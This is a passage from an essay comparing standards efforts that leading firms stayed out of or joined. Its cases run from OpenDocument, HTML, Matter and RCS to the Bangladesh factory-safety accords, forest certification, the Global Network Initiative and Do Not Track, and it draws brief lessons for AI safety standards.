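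The policy then ran into difficulties, many of which the state had caused. In its *Report on the Examination of the Information Technology Division's Policy* (2007), the Massachusetts Office of the State Auditor found merit in open formats but criticised almost every step of the plan. The state had issued the policy before testing the software it recommended. Tests completed in June 2006 confirmed disability groups' warnings that the programs did not meet the needs of employees who relied on assistive technology such as screen readers. Officials had promised savings of $26 million, based on what members of the project team called a "back of the envelope" analysis. The auditor pointed out that $8.5 million of this was the cost of replacing old computers, which the state would have had to pay whichever software it chose.

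In August 2006 the state let agencies keep Microsoft Office and add a plug-in that converted files to OpenDocument, and it moved the deadline from January to June 2007. Cover Pages' *Major Revision of Massachusetts Enterprise Technical Reference Model (ETRM)* (2007) records that Massachusetts accepted both OpenDocument and Microsoft's OOXML from 1 August 2007. Redmond Magazine's *Massachusetts Accepts Microsoft's OOXML* (2007) called this a reversal and a significant victory for Microsoft. A buyer's rule had put pressure on Microsoft, the absent firm, which responded by getting its own format onto the state's list.

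Microsoft also wanted ISO approval, which OpenDocument had obtained in 2006. Helm (2007), in *Office XML Loses Initial ISO Vote*, explained that approval would give the two formats equal standing and help Microsoft answer its critics in the public sector. Microsoft had given its specification to Ecma International, an industry association. Ecma published it as a standard and, in December 2006, submitted it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure.

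Approval required yes votes from at least two-thirds of the countries participating in the joint technical committee, and no votes from at most a quarter of all countries voting. In September 2007 the format missed both thresholds, with 53% in favour and 26% against, according to Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). Leenaars, in *ooXML*, a message to an Internet Society mailing list, reckoned that 14 of the committee's 30 original members had voted against. The committee had grown to 41 participating members by the time of the vote, and Leenaars wondered how many more would join before the next round. Opinio Juris' *Failed Microsoft Diplomacy* (2007) pointed to claims that Microsoft's business partners had crowded into the process that decided Sweden's vote, but the claims came from a blog with Linux sponsors, which was not a neutral source.

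The rules allowed countries to change their votes after a meeting to deal with objections. There were 3,500 comments, or just over 1,000 separate issues once duplicates were removed. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, discussed the issues they considered most important and voted on the rest. A month later the format passed with 75% in favour and 14% against (ISO, 2008). A formal standards body had now approved two standards for the same job, the second written around the leading firm's existing product.

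In May 2008 Microsoft announced that Office would also support OpenDocument, and an update released in April 2009 let users open and save files in that format. This counts as adoption by the definition used here, since anyone could check it by opening a file. But Office Open XML remained the default, and most people who type a letter never choose a file format, so OpenDocument did not become the format in which most people saved their work.

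### Web pages

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) stopped developing HTML, the language of web pages, in December 1999. It planned to move the web to XHTML, a version with stricter rules, and XHTML 2 was to be a redesign that would not work with many existing pages. In June 2004, at a W3C workshop in San Jose, the browser makers Opera and Mozilla asked the consortium to extend HTML instead. The participants voted against them by 14 to 8. Ian Hickson of Opera wrote that all the browser makers present favoured something like the proposal, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. Brendan Eich of Mozilla called the web that the majority wanted "just that -- a dream". Both accounts appear in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*.

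People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera then founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, or WHATWG, to continue developing HTML. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer had over 90% of users, did not join at first. It did little to help the W3C's plan either, since Internet Explorer could not properly display pages sent as XHTML until 2011. WHATWG could make progress without Microsoft because it planned to improve HTML gradually and to use scripts to supply features that Internet Explorer lacked. The W3C's XHTML 2, by contrast, required browser makers to build something new and millions of website owners to rewrite their pages.

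In 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, admitted that the attempt to switch the web to XML, the stricter format underlying XHTML, "didn't work", in a post quoted in *Reinventing HTML*. He said people who wrote web pages had not switched largely because browsers still displayed their untidy HTML without reporting errors. The W3C set up a new HTML group in 2007 and ran it alongside the XHTML 2 group for two years. In July 2009, the W3C announced in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* that it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire at the end of the year.

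That left two organisations working on HTML. WHATWG revised its text continuously, while the W3C published numbered versions, and the two texts disagreed in places. By 2017 Google and Microsoft had joined Apple and Mozilla in running WHATWG, so all the main browser makers were on its side. In April 2018 the W3C tried to approve a new version of the DOM, the interface through which scripts change a page. All four companies opposed it and it went no further, even though the W3C had hundreds of other members, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*.

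On 28 May 2019 the W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement to develop HTML and the DOM principally in WHATWG (W3C 2019). The W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 and agreed to review WHATWG's drafts and endorse those it found satisfactory. It may refuse to endorse a draft and, as a last resort, publish a different version, but WHATWG can then end the agreement. Most of the terms are not legally binding. The W3C said in its announcement that having two specifications that both claimed authority was generally harmful. It added that talks had begun in December 2017, after WHATWG, the breakaway group, made changes of its own by adopting a patent policy and several of the W3C's ways of working. The arrangement worked well enough that the two organizations extended it to further specifications in 2021.

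The W3C also promised to keep protecting accessibility and privacy, which matter to people who don't make browsers. Under the agreement, it has to persuade WHATWG's editors to address them. If they refuse, its main sanction is to withhold its endorsement, which browser makers don't need.

### Home devices

In the early 2010s, a light bulb from one company often did not work with a switch from another. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched the AllSeen Alliance in December 2013 to promote AllJoyn, a system that the chip company Qualcomm had developed. In July 2014, Intel, Samsung, Dell and others founded the Open Interconnect Consortium, with a competing specification. Both groups wanted to solve the same problem and had large chip and appliance makers as members. Their rivalry resembled that of the UNIX alliances of 1988.

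The contest between the AllSeen Alliance and the Open Interconnect Consortium lasted less than three years. Microsoft and Qualcomm, both AllSeen members, joined the consortium in February 2016, when it was renamed the Open Connectivity Foundation. AllSeen merged into it that October. The combined group had hundreds of members and later obtained ISO and IEC approval for its specification. The merger ended the split, but few people ever chose a household device because it supported the specification.

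Apple, Google and Amazon had meanwhile built their own home systems. Google bought the thermostat maker Nest in January 2014, Apple announced HomeKit that June, and Amazon launched its Echo speaker that November. The three companies controlled the phones and voice assistants that people used to operate their devices. A bulb manufacturer gained far more from making its bulbs work with Amazon's Alexa than from a certificate that Alexa did not recognise. Manufacturers therefore had to pay to support several systems at once, and none was big enough to make any of the three companies change its approach.

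In December 2019 Amazon, Apple, Google and the Zigbee Alliance, an older consortium for wireless home devices, announced that they would write a common standard. They hoped to have a draft by late 2020. The first version, by then called Matter, appeared in October 2022, almost nine years after AllSeen's launch. Governments had not required it. Each company could sell more speakers and phones if more devices worked with them, and by then none of the three looked likely to drive the others out of the market.

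Matter brought the leading firms into one standard, which lets a household control one device through several companies' systems. But each company decides when its own system will support a new type of device. Robot vacuum cleaners entered the standard in October 2023, for example, and Apple's Home app began to support them in March 2025. A buyer who checks only for the Matter logo can still end up with a device that their phone can't control.

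### Phone messaging

Rich Communication Services, or RCS, is the mobile industry's replacement for SMS text messages, with better pictures, read receipts and typing indicators. The GSM Association, which represents mobile operators, adopted the project in 2008. In 2016 it published the Universal Profile, a common version meant to work across networks. Google built RCS into its Android messaging app. Apple had run its own service, iMessage, since 2011, and kept RCS off the iPhone, so messages between iPhones and Android phones were still sent as SMS.

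For years, many operators also held back RCS by offering it late or in versions that did not connect with one another. Once Google had brought most Android users onto the service, Apple was the main holdout, and it could keep every iPhone owner off the network. Google campaigned publicly against Apple's position in 2022. In November 2023 Apple told 9to5Mac that it would support the Universal Profile the following year, and it did so with iOS 18.

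Apple said it chose RCS because it would work better across platforms than the alternatives, but that had been true for some time. Many people thought the explanation lay with the European Union, which had already forced Apple to change its charging port. The EU's Digital Markets Act can require the largest messaging services to work with others, and Jones (2023), in *Apple folds for a third time to the EU*, suggested that supporting RCS could ease the pressure from regulators. MacRumors' *Apple Likely Adopting RCS Messaging Standard to Comply With Chinese Law* (2024) dismissed this theory because the act does not mention RCS and because the EU had decided in February 2024 that iMessage was not important enough to fall under it. But Apple announced its RCS support three months before that decision, when it could not be sure of the result, so it may have been taking a precaution that turned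 out to be unnecessary.

The other theory concerns China. In July 2023 the country's industry ministry consulted on a rule about 5G messaging, which is based on RCS. According to a translation published by 9to5Google, phone makers would have had six months to complete the changes to the 5G phones they planned to sell. *iOS RCS Support Due to China* (2024) quotes a post by John Gruber, a writer with sources at Apple, who concluded that China had effectively forced Apple to support RCS, though he could not be certain. His sources were anonymous and the rule was a draft, but the theory fits the timing. A threat to iPhone sales in China would also explain the reversal better than an EU law that never named RCS. Both theories attribute Apple's decision to governments rather than to persuasion by the operators or Google.

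The version of RCS that Apple adopted in 2024 did not support end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Google had encrypted RCS chats between Android phones for years (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*), but not chats with iPhones. A later Universal Profile, version 3.0, provided a shared encryption method. Apple and Google started using it on 11 May 2026 (Apple, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta*), about 20 months after RCS came to the iPhone, and Apple now described itself and Google as the leaders of the effort.

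RCS messages between Apple and Android phones are end-to-end encrypted by default, but only if the mobile operators support it. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, welcomed the change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Gruber (2026), in *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* on his site Daring Fireball, doubted that all RCS messages would ever be encrypted, since both people's operators have to take part.

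The three largest American operators supported end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging on iOS from the first day, according to Engadget's *iOS end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling today in beta*. Three Japanese operators had followed by September, according to ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026). In Switzerland, RCS itself was only just reaching the iPhone in November, in a test version of iOS and only on Swisscom's network. Rechsteiner's *iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) reported that Swisscom would not confirm a launch and considered the timetable up to the manufacturers. There was no news from the other two Swiss operators. After the big holdout joined, the remaining gaps came from smaller firms that each had to do their part.

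Android users also still depend heavily on Google, which shows that an open specification can remain difficult to use without the firm that did most to spread it. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, have built an encrypted RCS app that doesn't need Google Messages. According to *GrapheneOS just built its own RCS messaging app* (Sharma, 2026), the app was still a proof of concept in November 2026, and its first release will rely on other Google software.

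### Why the outcomes differed

| Standard | Who stayed out | What they controlled | Who put pressure on them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHS (1976) | Sony, with its own format | a head start of about a year | distributors and shoppers | Sony made VHS machines from 1988 |
| OpenDocument (2005) | Microsoft, with its own format | the main office programs | public buyers | Office supported it from 2009, but not as the default |
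| XHTML 2 (begun before 2004) | browser makers, who founded WHATWG | the software that displays web pages | almost nobody | the W3C gave it up in 2009 and left HTML to WHATWG in 2019 |
| AllSeen and Open Interconnect (2013–14) | Apple, Google and Amazon, with their own systems | phones and voice assistants | device makers, weakly | little use; the three helped write Matter, released in 2022 |
| RCS (2008) | Apple, with iMessage | the iPhone | probably governments | iPhones supported it from 2024, with encryption from 2026 |

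Market share alone explains little about these outcomes. Sony made most of the early home video recorders, but its Betamax format lost to JVC's VHS. Three browser makers with less than a tenth of the market prevailed over the W3C, a consortium with hundreds of members. It mattered more whether others could do without the absent firm. JVC's allies had their own factories and shops, while the W3C had no widely used browser, so its specification depended on companies that had already rejected it.

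Leading firms rarely gave up their own systems. Microsoft added OpenDocument support to Office but kept its own format as the default, and Apple added RCS but still recommends iMessage for messages between its own devices. Supporting a second format costs a large software company fairly little and takes away one of its critics' arguments. This compromise is much harder to make with a safety rule, because a company cannot both delay a product for testing and release it on time.

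Firms that stayed out also tended to benefit. Browser makers gained control of HTML, Microsoft got its own ISO standard, Apple, Google and Amazon helped write Matter from the beginning, and Apple came to co-lead work on RCS encryption. Only Sony ended up worse off. A consortium that waits for a firm it needs will probably have to give up some control.

Outside pressure helped in some cases but did not always produce what those applying it wanted. Massachusetts asked for open formats, which helped give Microsoft a reason to have its own format recognised as open. If pressure from China did lead Apple to add RCS to the iPhone, it did so without improving privacy. Privacy improvements came later, through a different effort.

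### What case histories leave out

Historians and journalists write about contests with famous companies and a clear ending, and seldom about committees whose specifications nobody used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups write standards without the leading firm. Ten eventually persuade the firm to adopt their standard, ten end in a fork and 80 disappear. If writers cover half of the adoptions and forks but only one in 40 of the failures, a reader will find five adoptions, five forks and two failures. The adoption rate will then seem to be about 42% when it is actually 10%. Among the five cases, AllSeen comes closest to a quiet failure, and it is remembered partly because Matter came afterwards.

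The findings also depend on when a case history ends. A study finished in 2022 would have classed RCS as a fork, and one finished in 2010 would have missed the W3C giving up control of HTML.

Even a complete list of cases would leave the causes uncertain. XHTML 2 might have failed without WHATWG, since it asked millions of people to rewrite working pages for little benefit. OpenDocument's early programs had trouble with assistive technology regardless of Microsoft's absence. The market for connected household devices may have been too small in 2014 for any standard to matter. In each case, the leading firm's absence coincided with weaknesses that could have kept it away.

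An experiment could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen firms an early lead. Farrell and Simcoe note that natural experiments of this kind are hard to find, and that economists still dispute whether even the QWERTY keyboard, the best-known example, beat a better design. Case histories are therefore more useful for showing how a holdout can be won over, or can win, than for estimating how often either happens.

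## Case histories of safety rules that leading firms stayed out of

Even Apple had something to gain from RCS, but companies asked to pay for safer factories, better-managed forests or the protection of internet users' rights could expect much less in return. In all three fields, some large companies stayed out of the strictest scheme, and in factories and forests they set up their own schemes.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

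Unions and campaigners had a binding agreement on factory safety ready before the disaster that made it famous. It needed four clothing brands to sign before it could take effect, but only two had signed by 2012, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe*. The Worker Rights Consortium reports that Walmart said in 2011 it was "not financially feasible" to pay suppliers more for repairs such as proper fire exits. Both organisations had promoted the agreement and criticised the brands that refused to sign it.

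On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but managers sent several thousand garment workers back in. Auditors working to a voluntary industry standard had recently inspected two of the factories inside. The next month brands began signing the Accord, a version of an agreement they had earlier ignored, and over 200 eventually signed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to its legally binding terms and launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July. The Alliance had only 29 members, but they included the world's two largest retailers.

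*When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) gives the fullest comparison of the two groups, based on interviews with 69 people, including brand staff, union officials and factory owners.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency | a board dominated by business; unions only advised |
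| What bound the brands legally | fees of up to $500,000, orders from Bangladesh for two years, arbitration of disputes | fees of up to $1 million a year |
| Initial inspections | 1,454 | 662 |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Pay for workers when an unsafe factory closed | four to six months, from the employer | two months from an Alliance fund and two from the employer |

Both groups used the same safety standard because many factories sold to members of both, and inspectors asking for different fire doors would have caused problems for everyone. With the ILO's help, the groups agreed on rules based on Bangladesh's national building code and recognised each other's inspections in shared factories. Compatibility mattered only for the inspection rules, and the schemes still differed on who was in charge and what workers could do if a brand broke its promises.

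Unions could take an Accord brand to arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of its home country. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands in The Hague, and one later agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. Alliance brands faced no such risk. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns lost the right to supply any Accord brand, while each Alliance brand could decide whether to keep buying from it. One Accord factory reinstated nine workers with back pay after a six-month investigation. Another refused to take back 48 people it had sacked, and its owner closed it.

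The Alliance did better in some respects. It cut off about 15% of the factories it inspected, compared with 3% for the Accord. This could reflect stricter enforcement, but also worse factories or less patience. The Alliance's fund often paid workers from closed factories within days. Workers at closed Accord factories were entitled to more money but had to negotiate for it, and of eight factories that shut, only one had paid in full when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote. Some union officials who had signed the Accord told them they preferred the Alliance's speed. The Alliance's telephone helpline took 98,580 calls in a little over two years, about a fifth of them about safety, including reports of locked exits. The Accord received 67 formal complaints.

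When it ended in December 2018, the Alliance reported that 93% of the faults in its factories had been corrected and that 428 of its 654 active factories had finished all their repairs, according to RMG Bangladesh's *Alliance announces end of its tenure*. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) counted 131,953 violations in 1,621 Accord factories, of which the Accord had verified 97,235, or 74%, as corrected. The Alliance's higher rate may be partly due to the factories it had suspended, if their unfinished repairs were left out of the count.

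### What became of the Accord and the Alliance

The Alliance's members replaced it with a local monitoring body called Nirapon. Just Style's *Worker safety initiative Nirapon to exit Bangladesh* reports that factory owners complained they did not need another safety monitor alongside the planned RMG Sustainability Council, in which they would share control with brands and unions, and that Nirapon had to halt operations for six months. Nirapon, which represented 21 mostly North American brands, then left Bangladesh. It told Ecotextile News that it would keep monitoring more than 600 factories from abroad through another company.

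The Council took over the Accord's staff and inspections in Bangladesh. According to The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*, no authority could then force brands to leave a factory that was making no progress. This is true of brands outside the International Accord, the Accord's successor. But that agreement, first signed in 2021, legally binds its members. The International Accord (2026) announced that by September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, the most so far, buying from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

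Gap and Walmart had not signed the garment factory safety accord when it had 194 members. The union federation IndustriALL named both as non-signers, along with Levi Strauss and Amazon, in Just Style's *Levi Strauss, Gap, Walmart, Amazon urged to sign garment factory safety accord*. The Clean Clothes Campaign complained to Just Style that non-signers such as Gap and Target were benefiting from repairs that others had arranged. The model of self-enforcing agreements predicts this free-riding.

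The work is unfinished. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) shows that, by 30 June 2026, inspectors had found 95,912 hazards on their first visits to 1,773 factories and another 60,413 on later visits. They had verified 81% of the total as corrected, leaving almost 30,000. Factories keep developing new hazards, which accumulate if a scheme stops after one round of repairs. In October 2026, unions wrote to brands again after gas cylinders exploded at a garment factory, according to Global May Day's *Call for Solidarity* (2026).

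### Effects on factories and workers

In *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare garment workers with other workers, in the main garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large change, and wages rose by about 10%. These estimates include the effects of everything that followed the disaster, including a higher minimum wage, so they don't show what the Accord or the Alliance achieved. The results also depend on the analysis, as an earlier version of the paper found that women's wages had fallen by 20% by 2016.

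Some of the improvement may have involved job losses. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares Bangladesh's garment industry with a "synthetic" version, a weighted combination of comparison cases that estimates what would have happened without the disaster and the response to it. Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories than the synthetic version in 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers in 2017. Both studies could be right if small, dangerous workshops closed and the remaining jobs were better. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the comparison cases faced the same changes in the clothing trade.

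The only randomised evidence comes from the Alliance's side. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the Alliance in 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 people. Bangladeshi law required joint safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance enforced this rule in a randomly chosen half of the factories through some training and six months of close monitoring. Compliance rose by 0.22 standard deviations and an index of physical safety by 0.16. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs. Well-managed factories gained most, and badly managed ones did not improve. Several months later the gain in safety was no longer statistically significant.

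The Alliance helped fund the trial but had no right to review or veto the paper. The trial shows that a voluntary scheme can change what happens inside a factory when its members are large customers and it checks their suppliers. It doesn't compare the Alliance with the Accord, because that comparison would require similar factories under each.

The factory owners paid for most of this. Ahsan and Iqbal (2025), in *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?*, report that buyers' threats to end orders seem to have worked, but that owners had to bear the cost of compliance. Managers described in a London School of Economics blog said they had "no choice", while buyers were paying them lower prices. Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025), in *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, compared 179 firms that participated with 143 that did not, before and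 after the programmes. Labour productivity rose but profits and access to markets did not, so an owner who had foreseen these results would have had little reason to volunteer.

The government had its own programme, the Sustainability Compact, agreed with the European Union and the ILO, but the country had too few factory inspectors. Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020), in *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh*, found that the Accord made much more progress on safety, even though it was a group of customers without its largest potential members.

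### Two labels for wood

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, environmental groups turned to labels for wood from well-managed forests (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began in 1993. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. A year later, the American timber industry's trade association started its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and made participation a condition of membership.

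Meidinger (2002) explains in *Forest Certification as Environmental Law Making by Global Civil Society* that a certification programme has to verify both that its standards are appropriate and that certified companies meet them. The early SFI did little to verify compliance, because companies reported on themselves.

In August 1999, after protests at its shops, the American hardware chain Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. The protesters wanted FSC-certified wood, but very little was on sale in the United States. Instead of seeking FSC certification, most of Home Depot's timber suppliers chose to make their own certificate, the SFI, good enough for a retailer to accept. The SFI had introduced optional independent audits in 1998, and many more companies used them after the pledge. The SFI also added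 a product label, gave outsiders a share in setting the rules, and in 2007 became independent of the trade association.

Christine Overdevest, in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), saw this as a ratchet. Environmental groups and buyers kept comparing the SFI with the FSC in public, and the SFI closed some of the gaps they found. Cashore, Auld and Newsom, in *Governing through Markets* (2004), compared the United States with British Columbia, Britain, Germany and Sweden. The FSC did better where companies depended on customers who asked for its label, such as European importers. It did less well in the United States, where most wood stayed in the domestic market and strong landowner associations could offer an alternative.

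The two schemes became more alike partly because the FSC, the stricter one, relaxed a rule. It had wanted its label only on products made entirely of certified wood, but in 1997 it began to allow some uncertified material. This made the label practical for papermakers, who mix fibre from many forests, but it also meant that the label guaranteed less.

The SFI and FSC standards never merged. The SFI still let clear-cuts average up to 120 acres, for example, while the FSC's American rules set lower limits in some regions. By the early 2020s, companies had certified far more North American forest to the SFI's standard than to the FSC's. The ratchet argument also rests mainly on written rules and on who audits them. A rule about trees beside streams can become stricter without much change in where loggers stop cutting, and only measurements in the forest can show how much has changed.

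### Online rights

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) covers how internet companies respond when governments ask them to censor content or hand over user data. It grew out of a scandal in which Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the group in 2008 with human rights organisations, academics and investors. Members promise to interpret such demands narrowly, challenge those that seem unlawful, and let independent assessors examine how they handle them.

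The three founders were among the strongest internet companies of the day, but other leading firms joined late or not at all. Facebook joined in 2013, five years after the launch. Apple, Amazon and Twitter had still not joined after fifteen years, with no obvious loss of customers. Customers don't choose a phone because its maker belongs to the GNI, and the group had no equivalent of a clothing brand that could cancel an order.

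Telecoms companies first set up a separate group, the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, with principles similar to the GNI's but without its assessments. In 2017, about four years later, seven companies that made up most of the group joined the GNI and accepted assessment, including Vodafone, Orange and Telefónica. AT&T, the largest American company in the Dialogue, did not join.

Membership also showed less about a company's conduct than it seemed to. Each company chose its assessor from an approved list. The assessor reviewed policies and a sample of cases, and the GNI's board, which included company representatives, decided whether the company was making good-faith efforts to improve. Companies could withhold legally privileged information and trade secrets, and the law forbade them to disclose many national security orders. The first assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which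 ended in 2013, therefore could not examine the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed that year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned because the companies could not speak freely about those programmes.

Yahoo is the clearest example. In July 2016 the GNI published its second round of assessments, which again found that Yahoo was complying. That October, former employees told Reuters that the company had secretly searched all its users' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence in 2015. The assessors may have done everything the rules allowed and still missed the most important case.

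The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has continued to attract civil society groups, including the four in its *GNI Welcomes New Members* (2025). These groups add expertise and legitimacy, but they receive few government demands for user data, so their membership doesn't extend the rules to more users.

### Whether rivalry weakens or strengthens the rules

A rival scheme can operate without weakening safety, despite the common view that companies will pick the easier one. In Bangladesh, the Alliance used the Accord's inspection standard, cut off factories that failed to make repairs, and brought in retailers that had refused to sign anything binding. The two programmes together covered about 2,000 firms, nearly 60% of the industry.

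Whether the Alliance made workers safer overall depends on what Walmart and Gap would have done without it. If they would have done nothing, the Alliance brought protection to hundreds of factories. If public anger would eventually have driven them into the Accord, the Alliance let them avoid arbitration and a longer commitment. Walmart's refusal in 2011 suggests they would have done nothing, but it came before Rana Plaza, when refusing did a company much less harm.

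The opposite view is that rivalry strengthens the weaker scheme. Donaghey and Reinecke concluded that comparison with the Accord made the Alliance stronger than it would have been alone. After student protesters in the United States criticised the Alliance for leaving out workers, it created a labour committee. Nine months after the launch, the Alliance added a rule against reprisals at the committee's request, but the rule protected only workers facing "imminent and serious danger", a harder test than the Accord's. The Alliance never gave unions a vote or accepted binding arbitration. The SFI similarly improved its audits and opened up its board, but left forest managers more discretion than the FSC did.

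In both cases the weaker scheme copied provisions that outsiders could easily compare and that took little control away from its members. The brands could accept stricter inspections because their suppliers would pay for the repairs, but arbitration would have exposed the brands themselves. The stronger scheme did raise some of the weaker one's standards, but it had the least effect on the provisions that matter when a powerful member wants to break the rules.

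A strict scheme can lead weaker ones to improve only if it has enough members to be a credible alternative. The 2012 agreement had two signatures and led nobody else to raise their standards. Someone also has to keep comparing the schemes. The Alliance's improvements date mainly from its first years, when Rana Plaza was still in the news. In 2016 the Alliance and the Accord appeared to be converging, but the Alliance's successor later left Bangladesh, while the Accord went on to gain members.

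### Where AI differs

Clothing brands made other companies pay for safety. An AI developer that accepts a strict testing rule must pay for the tests and delay its own product, so it has more reason to resist than Walmart had. The brands could also enforce the rule by refusing to buy. When an AI developer is both the source of the hazard and the most powerful firm in the market, no customer has comparable power to enforce a rule on it.

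Factory inspectors had a national building code to work from, and engineers could check each other's column measurements. This helped the two groups agree on a standard quickly despite their differences. Developers have no equally settled code for dangerous capabilities or for protecting a model from theft. Under the Accord, about three-quarters of faults had been corrected after five years, a pace that would be far too slow for models that developers keep replacing.

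A safety standard that covers only some firms does more good in garment manufacturing and forestry than in AI. If 60% of garment factories repair their exits, the workers in those factories are safer whatever the other factories do. In AI, a single firm outside the standard may account for most of the danger, so a split into rival standards that was tolerable for timber could be much worse.

The GNI is the closest of the three cases to AI because its assessors, like assessors of AI, had to rely on companies for access to confidential systems and decisions. Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases* describe an initiative it has since launched to involve civil society and academics in AI governance. The GNI's record with Yahoo suggests that an AI standards body should publish what its assessors could not examine along with their conclusions. Otherwise, a certificate can look the same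 whether they saw everything or almost nothing.

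## Case histories in which the leading firms took part

A leading firm's absence harms a standard only if the standard would have been better with the firm involved. Groups that the strongest firms did join give some idea of whether it would have been. One such group wrote a privacy standard that most websites ignored. Two American safety codes led to Supreme Court cases after manufacturers used them against competitors. A European committee that included staff from several of the largest technology companies did not finish its AI standards by the date they were due to be needed under the law.

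### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a web browser setting that signaled a user's preference not to be tracked. When a user switched it on, the browser attached a short code, "DNT: 1", to every request for a page, image or advertisement. Microsoft added the setting to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple to Safari a month later and Google to Chrome in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN.

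The W3C set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011 to decide what a company should do when it received the code. Browser makers, advertising companies and privacy campaigners took part, and an Intel employee was one of the chairs. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), the group's rules for websites, lists two Google employees and two people from a civil liberties group among its editors. Google had interests on both sides, since it made a browser but earned most of its money from advertising.

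In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the American industry's privacy programme, announced at the White House that its members would honour browsers' Do Not Track signal. On 31 May, Microsoft said its next browser would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers could accept losing data on the few people who would look for the setting, but not on everyone who kept a popular browser's default settings. They eventually prevailed on this point. The final specification, Fielding and Singer's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), forbids an ordinary browser from sending the signal unless the user has chosen it.

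The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. In 2013 the alliance proposed that companies stop keeping the addresses of the pages a person visited but still be allowed to record general interests, such as "interested in travel", according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). A company could not have kept a record that someone had read a particular hotel review, but it could still have shown that person hotel advertisements for weeks. People who objected to targeted advertising would have had to use the alliance's own opt-out. The group rejected the proposal that July, after nearly two years, eight face-to-face meetings and thousands of emails.

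People on both sides then left. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, resigned in the summer, and the co-chair Peter Swire left to join a task force on National Security Agency surveillance. The alliance withdrew on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained in a letter to the W3C that the group still had not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused Swire of abandoning the W3C's procedures. Mayer had similarly described the group's way of working as "the absence of process". The Center for Digital Democracy blamed the advertisers in *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, arguing that the work would have ended a year earlier if Google, Yahoo and the large advertising companies had wanted it to succeed. But Microsoft urged the group to continue, according to Consumer Watchdog, and some advertising associations stayed.

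The group went on for another five years. Its final specification defines tracking, roughly as collecting data about someone's activity across different websites or using the data outside the site it came from. But it does not say what a company must do when it receives the signal. By 2018 all the major browsers could send it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Too few websites responded, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari a month later. The University of Oxford (2020) pointed out that websites could combine the setting with other browser details to identify a user, so turning it on could make a person slightly easier to track.

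The leading firms' participation secured the easier half of the standard, the browser setting. Browser makers could add it at little expense, but obeying it would have cost advertisers and the websites they paid a good deal of revenue. Without the advertisers, the group might have agreed on strict rules by 2012, but advertisers would have been just as free to ignore those rules.

### Global Privacy Control

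In 2020 a group that included the browser makers Mozilla and Brave, the search company DuckDuckGo and The New York Times introduced Global Privacy Control, a successor to Do Not Track. Google, Apple and Microsoft were not among the founders. It works in much the same way, by having the browser send a short code with each request. But California law lets residents stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and businesses must treat the signal as a request to stop. The legislature had defined selling and sharing, so nobody had to wait for advertisers and campaigners to agree on what "tracking" meant.

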